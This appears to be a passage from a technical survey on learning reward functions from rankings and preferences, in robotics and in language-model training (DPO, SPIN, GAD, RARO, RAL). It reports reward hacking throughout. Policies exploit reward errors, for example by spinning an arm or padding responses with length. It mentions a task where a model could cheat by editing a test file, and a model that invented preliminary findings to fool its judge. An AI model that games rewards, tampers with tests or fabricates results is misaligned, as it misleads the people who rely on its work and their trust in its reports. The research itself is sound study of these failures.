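To reconstruct the feeding robot's error, let y be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the person's mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. Part of the true reward penalises distance from the mouth, so it behaves like −|y|. When the spoon approaches from the front, y is negative, so −|y| equals y. Both are −30 at 30 centimetres in front of the mouth, but at 20 centimetres behind it, −|y| is −20 and y is 20.

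If every recording stayed in front of the face, no comparison could distinguish the two formulas. In Tien and colleagues' data, few low-reward states lay behind the mouth, and the network learned something close to y. The trained robot moved the spoon to the mouth and then towards the back of the head. It still succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, probably because the spoon passed the mouth on the way.

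On Reacher, the recordings contained a slight correlation between high reward and fast joint movement, and the network learned a small positive weight on speed. If that weight is 0.02 per unit of speed, and speeds in the recordings differ by at most 10, the error changes the difference between any two rewards by at most 0.2 and rarely changes which ranks higher. But a policy that reaches a speed of 500 gains 10 in extra reward at every step. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin, even though the same reward correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of a successful reach.

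The scratching robot learned to turn the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch. Its reward put too much weight on the movement of two joints and, like the feeding robot's reward, wrongly used a signed difference instead of a distance.

### Distractors, noise and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the reward network's inputs. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, so joint angles and speeds are distractors. The policy got worse as the reward network received more of these distractors, and it improved drastically when all of them were removed. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its error involved the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

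They also simulated imperfect judges, who sometimes chose the worse option, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs of poor trajectories or reversed one answer in ten. The rewards' accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high while the policies became much worse. Some rewards with 99.5 percent accuracy on validation data produced worse policies than others with 98.5 percent. In one experiment, fewer than 3 percent of the labels were wrong, and adding comparisons with the same error rate seemed to make the results worse. T-REX tolerated far more errors on Hopper, so a method that tolerates noise on one task may not tolerate it on another.

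Comparing a learned reward directly with the true reward can mislead in the same way. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between two rewards over a chosen set of states and ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. On the feeding task, a reward trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on clean labels when EPIC was computed over the training data (0.136 against 0.165). Over the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, the noisy-label reward was farther away (0.164 against 0.130).

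Missing inputs to the reward network also caused failures. When the feeding robot's reward network received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4 percent of attempts. A policy with the same limited inputs succeeded in 99 percent of attempts when trained on the true reward, so only the reward network needed information about the food.

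In the scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to work this out, but it didn't learn the rule even when Tien and colleagues added more comparisons or increased its size. Performance rose sharply when they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened. People may therefore have to supply the important concepts as well as the comparisons.

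### Looking inside the reward

Tien and colleagues found these errors partly with saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward responds to small changes in each input. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) had earlier combined such maps with hand-made inputs. Its networks were trained to reproduce known rewards directly, which should be easier than learning from comparisons. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal block placed in either of two corners of a grid. The saliency map suggested that the network used only the picture after each move. Because an agent that reaches the goal covers it, Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a reward of about 1 whenever no goal was visible.

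Editing the pictures confirmed this. With the goal deleted, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals in the picture and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1.

The learned reward gave the wrong values in a grid that always had two goals, yet policies trained on it performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward. It was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative everywhere else, so going to a goal was still the best choice. The learned reward would have failed badly if the grid had contained an object that made all the goals disappear. Inspecting a reward can therefore reveal what it responds to, but finding out whether an error matters requires training a policy on it.

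### Rewards that teach only one policy

Ibarz and colleagues had already frozen a learned reward and trained a new agent on it in Atari games. The new agent could fail even when the original agent had played well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied the problem in more detail in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). As in Christiano and colleagues' system, they trained a first policy alongside the reward, here using 2,000 answers from a simulated judge over 50 rounds. They then froze the reward, trained new policies from random starting weights and scored them with the true reward.

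One experiment on HalfCheetah varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, ten rewards were learned and five new policies were trained on each reward. Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips explain this. When a policy trains for longer, most of the clips the judge sees show it running well, so the data contain little clumsy movement and hardly any of the transition from clumsy to competent. A new policy starts out clumsy, and the reward has the least data on that behaviour. Tien and colleagues' result on the same robot fits this. Their recordings covered everything from random to expert behaviour, and the larger datasets gave a reward that roughly agreed with the true one. But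 they also used up to 26 times as many comparisons, so coverage may not be the only reason. In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that longer training did not harm relearning in this way.

McKinney and colleagues tested ensembles in another grid, where the agent has to stay in one of two rooms. The first policy rarely visited the outer room, so the data barely constrained the reward there, and a single network could give some cells in that room a higher reward than any cell in the correct room. With one network, some new policies did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the outputs of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

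Averaging helps because different networks tend to make different errors outside their data. If the errors were independent, averaging five networks would cut the standard deviation of the error to 1/√5, or about 45 percent, of a single network's, so false peaks would be lower. The first policy performed about equally well with or without the ensemble, so testing only that policy would not have revealed the benefit.

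McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that fails this test hasn't really learned a reward function. They would call it a way of learning a policy from preferences, with the reward as a temporary aid. That may be enough for a designer who needs one policy in one environment and can discard the reward afterward.

### Why the ranking game is exposed

The ranking game is prone to relearning failures because its reward measures the difference between the expert and the current policy. In the three-state example with k = 10, if the reward is frozen once the policy matches the expert, every state has a reward of 5. A new policy that spends most of its time in state C then gets no more reward for leaving. In states that neither the expert nor the final policy visits, the frozen reward is whatever the network happens to output.

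Freezing the reward earlier doesn't solve the problem. The first-round values, 8.75, 5 and 1.25, are at least highest in A, but a policy that maximises them will spend all its time there if it can, whereas the expert spends 70 percent. During the game, the reward player corrects this by lowering the reward in A, but it can't do so once the reward is frozen.

Sikchi and colleagues list as a limitation of rank-game that they learned effective policies but did not obtain robust rewards that others could reuse. A designer who still has the expert's recordings can get around this by rerunning the game for each new agent, but each rerun requires another full round of training in the environment, with two players instead of one.

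The schedule and data should affect how flat the reward becomes. Suppose the agent visits A, B and C with frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for the first 100 rounds, then matches the expert's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the next 900. If the policy is the leader, the reward player discards the early rounds and the final reward is flat. If the reward is the leader, the reward player keeps those rounds, and the final rewards for A, B and C are 5.2, 5 and 3.8, which still steer a new policy away from C.

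An offline ranking should help more, because recorded failures never improve. Suppose D also ranks the expert above a recording with visits (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), with equal weight on both comparisons. When the policy matches the expert, the rewards are 6.4, 5.7 and 1.8. These calculations set each state's reward independently, so only a relearning test could show whether the advantage carries over to a neural network. One could run that test on the door and pen tasks, where rank-game already uses ten ranked recordings.

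### Remedies that use the expert's data

One remedy is to make the reward depend only on the state. If someone swaps a car's pedals, a reward for pressing the left pedal stops making sense, but a reward for being on the road remains valid. AIRL, one of the adversarial methods that Chirra and colleagues compared, learns state-only rewards for this reason, and its developers tested them on new agents and in new environments. However, the reward in the three-state example depends only on the state and still becomes flat. Most of Sikchi and colleagues' experiments also used state-only rewards, so this restriction alone evidently did not make rank-game's rewards reusable.

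The strongest positive result comes from f-IRL, which Sikchi also helped develop. McKinney and colleagues report that new policies trained on its frozen rewards matched the expert. f-IRL calculates how changing the reward's parameters would alter the divergence between the policy's visits and the expert's, then adjusts the reward to reduce that divergence. Once the visits match, the reward should stop changing instead of flattening out, which may be why it can still train new policies. However, rank-game clearly outperformed f-IRL on Humanoid, so the method with the more reusable reward did not always produce the better policy.

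Another option is to learn the reward without training a policy alongside it. Random expert distillation does this by estimating, from the expert's data alone, which states and actions are typical of the expert. The resulting reward cannot depend on a policy, though it could still be wrong about states the expert never visits.

### Remedies that use more or better comparisons

Tien and colleagues tried to correct misidentification by collecting new comparisons for 50 rounds, since a judge who sees the arm spinning can rank that behaviour lower, but the policies still performed poorly. In each round, they sampled ten trajectories from the newest policy, ranked them against one another and against the earlier data, and trained both the reward and the policy further. The reward's accuracy stayed high throughout. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the region covered by the data,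 using a classifier that distinguished training data from the policy's behaviour. This made the results worse, because the policy could exploit errors in the classifier as well as in the reward.

Rank-game always compares the expert with the current policy. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the reward, rank-game adds its next trajectories to D, ranked below the expert's, and the reward for those states falls. This should protect the policy during the game, but a new policy that trains on a frozen reward gets no such correction.

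Choosing comparisons carefully may work better than adding more of them. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid tasks with deliberate false clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples whenever it moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, so a network may learn to reward standing still. Their method picks the recording whose rank would give the most information about the network's weights, and a judge places it in a single ordered list, which implies a comparison with every other recording on the list. In the version where the agent has to cross a strip of lava, the method's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning with the same number of questions. The method had the highest average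 on five of the six tasks, but with only five runs per task the statistical support is modest. The method may also be sensitive to a judge's mistakes, since one misplaced recording produces many wrong comparisons.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that learns a correction to a flawed, hand-written reward. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, has a judge compare the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, and fits the correction to the judge's answers. A penalty keeps the correction near zero where the hand-written reward already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one.

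The direction of the correction matters. Suppose a hand-written boat-racing reward gives 10 in the harbour, 8 on the course and 5 in the lagoon, and the reference policy stays in the lagoon. The first policy goes to the harbour, and the judge prefers the lagoon. If the method raised the lagoon's reward above 10, the next policy would stay in the lagoon. Lowering the harbour's reward below 5 instead sends the next policy to the course, the best of the three, after a single comparison. But the method can stop too early. If an even better place had a hand-written reward of 3, the policy would never go there, because the judge would prefer the course to the lagoon and the reward would already rank them in that order.

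Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method with simulated judges on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small gardening game. It matched or outperformed methods that learn a reward from scratch. In a relearning test on the first three tasks, new policies with different random seeds came close to optimal performance. Training for longer than during the repair gave the same or better results for traffic control and pandemic restrictions, but performance on insulin dosing eventually declined.

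The repair depends on the hand-written reward containing useful information. When the method started from a randomly initialised reward network instead, it did not reach near-optimal performance in the gardening game. Rank-game also starts from a randomly initialised network, so a designer would need a rough reward before using the repair there. The reference policy can be poor, since replacing it with a random one hardly changed the results.

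The table lists the source of the evidence for each remedy. Sikchi and colleagues classify AIRL and f-IRL as ranking games, but both use the supremum loss and compare only the expert with the agent. The evidence in the last four rows comes from preference learning without expert demonstrations, so those remedies may not carry over to a reward that changes as the policy approaches the expert.

| Remedy | Setting of the test | Result |
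|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | Ranking game with L_k | Good policies, rewards not reusable |
| f-IRL | Ranking game with expert-agent comparisons only | New policies matched the expert |
| Fresh comparisons | Preference learning, simulated judge | Misidentification persisted |
| Five-network ensemble | Preference learning in one grid world | New policies at least as good as the first |
| Carefully chosen comparisons | Offline preference learning in grid worlds | Fewer false clues learned, modest evidence |
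| Reward repair | Hand-written reward plus preferences | Relearning worked on three tasks, longer training hurt one |

### A test procedure

The following tests are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Experimenters can score the policies with the hidden true reward. A designer without one needs people to watch the policies, but a few comparisons should be enough to catch failures such as a spinning arm or a spoon behind someone's head.

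1. Check the reward on held-out comparisons. Hold back whole trajectories, so that no test clip overlaps with the training data. Low accuracy means that the network hasn't learned the judge's ranking. High accuracy shows only that the reward works on behaviour like that in the data. In a ranking game, this test needs the offline comparisons. A policy that matches the expert is indistinguishable from it, so accuracy on expert-agent comparisons falls to chance even when training has succeeded.

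2. Compare the learned policy with a known good one under the learned reward. The expert's recordings can serve as the good policy. If the learned policy behaves worse but gets the higher return, the reward is wrong. If the good policy gets the higher return, as on HalfCheetah, then policy training has failed, and better training may fix it. A near tie between two good policies is normal at the end of a ranking game and says nothing about whether the reward is reusable.

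3. Freeze the reward and train new policies with different random seeds. The algorithm and the number of steps should stay the same as before. If the first policy is good and the new ones are bad, the reward works only in combination with its original partner. One run isn't enough. If a reward fails one new policy in three, a single run will miss the problem 67 percent of the time, and five runs will miss it 13 percent of the time.

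4. Repeat the relearning test with changed dynamics, such as a heavier robot. Because the changed task may simply be harder, the designer also needs a benchmark, either a policy trained there on the true reward or a rerun of the whole game. If the benchmark succeeds and the new policies fail, having passed the previous test, the reward depends on how the old environment responded. Sikchi and colleagues' experiment with a heavier Hopper doesn't answer this question, because the reward player kept learning after the change. A pass covers only the change that the designer tried. Michaud and colleagues' reward passed with a second goal, but would have failed with an object that removed the goals.

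5. Train a new policy for much longer than the reward's original partner. If its return under the learned reward keeps rising while its behaviour gets worse, it has found an error that shorter training did not reach. If its behaviour stays good, the reward can probably withstand a somewhat stronger learner.

When a reward fails only the last test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as during reward learning. This may be enough to retrain the same agent. It is less helpful to someone who saved the reward to use with a more powerful algorithm, which could find the same error in the reward in fewer steps.

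## Ranking games with language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the ranking game, the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, the text so far is the next state, and the finished response is the trajectory. The environment adds no randomness, and the reward usually comes once, at the end, so the visitation distribution reduces to π(y | x), the probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y. The expert is a person or a stronger model. The expert-agent comparison ranks the expert's collected response to each prompt, called the reference below, above the policy's new response.

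Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on references, is behavioural cloning with tokens as actions. In the game, the reward player instead scores the model's own whole responses. This difference matters most when a model should reason before answering. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out that many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so maximising the probability of the expert's answer would mean summing over all of them. In the game, the model writes some reasoning and an answer, and the reward player only has to score the answer. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) used the game to train models to multiply four-digit numbers. With the same correct products as references, supervised fine-tuning gave 0.5 percent accuracy and the game gave 94.9 percent.

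In training on human preference labels, people make the comparisons, and the designer usually fits a reward to them once and then freezes it. The ranking game needs no human labels, and its comparisons change as the model changes. However, the reference is the better answer in every comparison, so the reward player gets no data on which of two wrong answers is closer to being right.

### Folding the reward into the policy

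Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward player. It starts from a common objective for language models:

maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a fixed reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and the KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the responses that π writes. It grows as π moves away from π_ref, so a large β keeps the model close to where it started. As Cai and colleagues derive in an appendix, the best policy is

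π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β · ln Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

Solving the same formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x)

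Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, which one can read off from the policy's own probabilities. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. With y⁺ for the better response and y⁻ for the worse, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

−ln σ( β · ln(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β · ln(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

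where σ is the logistic function. Minimising this loss fits the reward and the policy in one step. The policy player has nothing left to do, because the policy is already the best response to the reward that it implies.

Suppose that π_ref gives a good answer 20 percent of the time and a bad one otherwise, and that β is 0.1. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the good answer by e, from 0.25 to 0.68, so the trained policy gives it 40 percent of the time. Conversely, if training has moved the policy from 20 to 40 percent, the implied reward gap is about 0.1.

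The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −3 give the same loss as 1 and −1, even though the first pair means the model has become less likely to write either response. Other responses, which no comparison covers, must then have become more likely. DPO on a fixed dataset also never updates its comparisons, so it is a limiting case of the game, like T-REX.

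### SPIN, DITTO and one snapshot

Two methods from 2024 applied this idea to reference responses and returned to training in repeated rounds, as in the original game. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which has the current model answer the prompts, ranks the dataset's responses above the model's, trains on these pairs and repeats. The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through one pass of supervised fine-tuning. After one iteration, SPIN did about as well as DPO trained on 62,000 new preference examples, and after two it did better on most test datasets.

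With unlimited data, SPIN would stop changing the model once its responses followed the same distribution as the references. Each pair would then be equally likely in either order, so a margin of m would give a loss of −ln σ(m) half the time and −ln σ(−m) the other half. The average loss is lowest at m = 0, where the model stays the same.

DITTO, from *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), also compares the model's outputs with one another. It ranks the demonstrations above the current outputs, and the current outputs above earlier ones. With three generations of outputs, this gives six kinds of comparison instead of the three that involve demonstrations. In a user study, participants specified email-writing tasks and supplied demonstrations. DITTO's emails won 68.8 percent of comparisons, against 55.5 percent for supervised fine-tuning and 46.9 percent for a model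 with prompts the participants refined themselves.

DITTO's additional comparisons, which rank later outputs above earlier ones, are correct only if training has improved the model, and repeated DPO does not guarantee that. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. In each round they ranked the expert's answers above fresh answers from the model. Accuracy was 40.7 percent before the first round and 40.4, 32.5 and 32.2 percent after the three rounds. Ranking later outputs above earlier ones in this run would have made most of the informative comparisons false. Accuracy may have fallen because the loss does not penalize making both responses less likely, though Cai and colleagues did not test this.

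*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the rounds again. It uses a form of distillation, which means training a small model, the student, on the responses of a stronger one, the teacher. The student answers every prompt once before any training. SODA then fine-tunes the student briefly on the teacher's responses and applies DPO, pairing the teacher's response as the better one with the student's original response as the worse one.

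The worse responses work best when they come from the student itself. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.2 with its own responses, where 50 means parity with GPT-4o. It scored 48.0 with responses from a different small model and 47.7 with deliberately poor text from GPT-4o-mini. But updating the student's responses during training lowered the score, to 48.5 with responses from step 100 and 47.8 with responses from step 200. Chen and colleagues explain that the improved student's answers are no longer reliably worse than the teacher's. New comparisons therefore reflect the student's current behaviour better, but fewer of them rank the two responses correctly. SPIN benefited from its second iteration, so the right amount of updating probably depends on how far the model still is from the source it imitates.

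### GAD: a reward player for chat responses

In late 2025, two papers returned to a separate reward player that trains alongside the policy. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their method GAD, for generative adversarial distillation. Its reward player, the discriminator, is a copy of the student with an additional output that gives each response a single score, D. For a teacher's response y_T and a student's response y_S, its loss is

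−ln σ( D(y_T) − D(y_S) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss that T-REX uses for offline rankings, applied to the expert-agent comparison. The student's reward is D(y_S). In one test, a small student scored 48.9 on the main test set with the Bradley-Terry loss and 47.9 with GAIL's classification loss.

Training begins with a warm-up of one pass through the data, in which the student trains on the teacher's responses and the discriminator learns to tell them from the student's. The next two passes alternate between one student update and one discriminator update per batch. The student learns through GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt (eight here) and normalizes their rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The scale of D therefore hardly matters, since rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 lead to the same update as 0.2,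 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This removes much of the difficulty of choosing k in rank-game.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the prompts were 200,000 user requests from the LMSYS-Chat dataset. GPT-4o scored the responses on the same scale as in the SODA experiments. The score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 50.0 to 50.6 with supervised fine-tuning and to 52.1 with GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. When people compared responses, GAD won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30 percent in almost every pairing.

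Longer responses may explain part of the gain in the scores GPT-4o gave. On the main test set, GAD made responses 11 to 36 percent longer, depending on the student, and all five students wrote longer responses than the teacher. The students with supervised fine-tuning stayed within 4 percent of the teacher's length. GPT-4o's instructions listed level of detail as a factor to consider, so it may have scored longer responses higher.

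SODA raises the question of whether GAD's reward player is worth the extra time and memory. With the same teacher and data, SODA equalled or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. It took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27 percent less memory. One snapshot of the student's mistakes seems to be enough for chat responses, but the results look different when the model has to reason.

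### RARO: a critic that can declare a tie

Cai and colleagues trained models to reason, using only experts' final answers. In their method, RARO, the reward player is a critic that reads a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons in writing, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
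|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that is right with probability p receives an average reward of p by choosing, so it should declare a tie whenever p is below 0.55. The policy then receives a certain 0.6 instead of a reward decided at roughly even odds. The game is general-sum because the two players' rewards total 1.15 after a tie and 1 after any other verdict.

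In RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic, and each training step updates it on a mixture of answers and verdicts. Half of the critic's pairs come from the current policy and half from a store of all earlier pairs. Because the two roles share a model, a step takes only 15 to 32 percent longer than in ordinary reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. However, RARO needs more steps because the critic has to learn to judge answers, which the program can already do.

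The table gives accuracy on Countdown and on DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems. For poetry, it gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human poet's.

| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Repeated DPO, best round | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
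| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

RARO probably outperforms DPO because the expert's responses contain only answers, without the reasoning behind them. DPO uses the probability of those responses in training, which pushes the model towards answering immediately. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model did no better with a limit of 4,096 tokens than with 256, whereas RARO rose from 33.1 to 61.3 percent and learned to try combinations, check them and start again.

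The critic also remains useful after training. Using it to judge a knockout tournament among 16 of the 7-billion-parameter model's own answers raised the model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8 to 68.4 percent. None of those answers came from an expert, so the critic must have learned something about correctness as well as about the experts' habits. Nobody trained a new policy on the frozen critic, so this isn't a relearning test.

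### The 2026 methods

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combined the game with a checker. In its method, VARL, a response that fails the checker earns the policy a reward of 0, and one that passes earns the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it. On bug fixing, where plain reinforcement learning trained the model to rewrite whole programs, VARL kept edits as small as human ones. It raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about as much as plain reinforcement learning did.

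Bou and colleagues' method, RAL, uses no checker. Its judge is a separate language model, which can be much larger than the policy. The judge takes the prompt and one answer, without the reasoning, as input and estimates the probability D that the answer is a reference. RAL trains the judge as an ordinary classifier and uses D as the policy's reward. With the best possible judge, D equals rank-game's optimal reward with k = 1. Damani and colleagues chose the same reward because it is bounded. They showed that maximising it reduces the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, which is the usual name for the divergence in Sikchi and colleagues' analysis.

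Bou and colleagues tested RAL on tasks that have a checker, which they used only for evaluation. Countdown-Code is a version of Countdown in which the model edits a small program and could cheat by changing the program's test file. In the chemistry task, the model works out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
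|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 86.1% (0.6 billion) | 94.9% (4 billion) | 93.8% |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 71.8% (1.7 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 77.3% (8 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) | 67.9% |

With the larger judges, RAL matched the checker on the first two tasks, with differences within the margin of error. However, RAL trained for longer, and each figure is a run's best score on the evaluation set. On the chemistry task, RAL clearly beat the checker. A checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives no guidance when all the answers to a prompt are wrong, whereas a judge can still rank some wrong answers above others. But supervised fine-tuning did far better than either, so the game is not always the best use of references.

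Results differ on how large the reward player should be. Ye and colleagues found that a discriminator larger than the student slightly lowered GAD's scores. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the discriminator started as a copy of the policy, and without the checker the model learned to make small edits but didn't become more accurate. RAL's judges improved with size. Spotting a wrong product requires some arithmetic, so a weak judge may learn only what a correct answer looks like, but a strong one may win too easily when the two sets of responses differ in style.

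Other papers have adapted the game to different data. *GLARE* (2026) trains a discriminator to rank a real response above several samples from the current model, and uses the discriminator's scores to train a model that predicts how meetings continue. *TAD* (2026) applies the game to control again, learning a reward for robot policies from a fixed set of a teacher's trajectories.

### When the model catches up with its source

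The assumption that the expert's answer is better fails for individual prompts long before the policy matches the expert overall. Every expert answer in the Countdown data is correct, so once the policy solves 54 percent of the puzzles, more than half of the expert-policy comparisons rank one correct answer above another. A critic can still tell the two apart by habits that don't matter, such as the order in which the expert writes the numbers.

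RARO's remedy is to let the critic label a pair of answers a tie. After about 150 steps, it did so for around 70 percent of pairs. Without this option, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 38.6 percent. When the critic had to classify single answers instead of comparing two, accuracy fell to 36.9 percent and the policy's reward became much noisier.

RAL classifies single answers and has no tie option, yet it worked on multiplication even as the judge's accuracy approached 50 percent, because its scores still tended to be higher for answers with smaller errors. Combining such a judge with GRPO can still be risky. Four answers with scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 are nearly equal, but after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the scores become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Small random differences then change the policy as much as real differences would, whereas in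 rank-game the signal fades as the reward flattens. Cai and colleagues left the division by the standard deviation out of RARO because they found it introduced bias.

SODA avoids the problem by using only students that are much weaker than their teacher. Chen and colleagues expect its comparisons to become unreliable for students of roughly 72 billion parameters or more.

### Judging by length and style

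A reward player can separate two sets of responses by any difference between them, including ones unrelated to quality. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fixed student's responses and then froze it. After about 300 steps of training against the frozen discriminator, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, nearly four times the teacher's average. When the discriminator kept learning, training ran for thousands of steps without this failure.

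Continued learning doesn't always help. In Damani and colleagues' story-writing experiment, a discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories rose and fell repeatedly as the policy adapted to the discriminator. They then had another language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and showed the discriminator only the summaries. Training became more stable and the stories improved. With this method, the designer has to choose what the summaries include, as the designers of early apprenticeship learning had to choose features. ROPD, a method described in *TAD*, goes further by turning the differences between teacher and student into written scoring criteria for each prompt.

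Bou and colleagues compared RAL with a frozen judge on a task with no correct answer. The model had to write an abstract for a research paper. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the model's prompt did not mention this. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each generated abstract next to a real one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. With this judge, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, outside the target field. With RAL's trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed varied.

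Their hardest task shows a limit of any judge that only compares texts. A model wrote the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Biomedical researchers shown the real and generated abstracts together mistook one for the other 55 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent before training and 21 to 37 percent for three leading commercial models. The margins of error are about 9 points, so the gain from training is uncertain for human readers. It is much clearer for a panel of five language models, which chose wrongly 35 percent of the time after training with RAL, up from at most 4 percent. But the model's later abstracts motivate their hypotheses with made-up preliminary findings, because real abstracts report such findings and the model had none to draw on. The reward favours convincing inventions when real results are missing, so Bou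 and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

### Collapse and oscillation

The reward player can also stop being useful. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's written reasoning, the critic labeled every pair a tie, so the policy received 0.6 for any answer and learned nothing from it. When they removed the store of earlier answers, the policy cycled through a few tricks that the critic no longer detected. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic again ended up labeling pairs as ties. Accuracy on DeepMath was 35.9 percent without the reasoning and 35.4 percent without the store, no better than supervised fine-tuning. The full method also oscillated on poetry, though the poems improved overall.

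For the grant abstracts, RAL added a store of earlier answers to its judge's training. The store serves the same purpose as the old trajectories in rank-game's reward-led schedule. RAL also scored responses with a copy of the judge whose weights move only part of the way towards the newly trained ones at each update. The judge's accuracy on old abstracts stayed high, while its accuracy on new ones repeatedly fell and recovered.

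RAL also limits the judge's training. After a warm-up period, it skips the judge's update whenever the judge's recent accuracy exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum number of skips in a row. Rank-game instead trains the reward until it stops improving. With language models, a judge that recognises every generated answer gives all of them rewards near zero, which leaves the policy little signal about which came closest. GAD addresses the same imbalance by warming up both the student and the discriminator. Removing the student's warm-up lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter student from 50.8 to 49.7, and removing the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below supervised fine-tuning.

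These measures reduce the instability but don't remove it. Damani and colleagues say they limited it through engineering effort, and RAL's success on the grant abstracts still rose and fell during training.

### Independent routes to the same game

The papers on GAD, RARO, SODA and RAL do not cite Sikchi and colleagues. GAD, RARO, RAL and VARL grew out of GAIL and generative adversarial networks, while SODA grew out of DPO. Their ranking-game structure seems to have developed independently, including the Bradley-Terry form of the expert-agent comparison and, in RAL and VARL, the same bounded reward as rank-game.

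Unlike rank-game, GAD, RARO and RAL do not combine expert data with rankings of poor behaviour. They train the reward player only to separate references from the model's own responses. Rank-game's success in the door and pen tasks depended on ten ranked trajectories of mixed quality. The equivalent for mathematics might be a ranking of failed proofs, with one that goes wrong in the last line placed above one that goes wrong in the first. DITTO comes closest by ranking recent outputs above old ones, but it assumes that order instead of using a judge.
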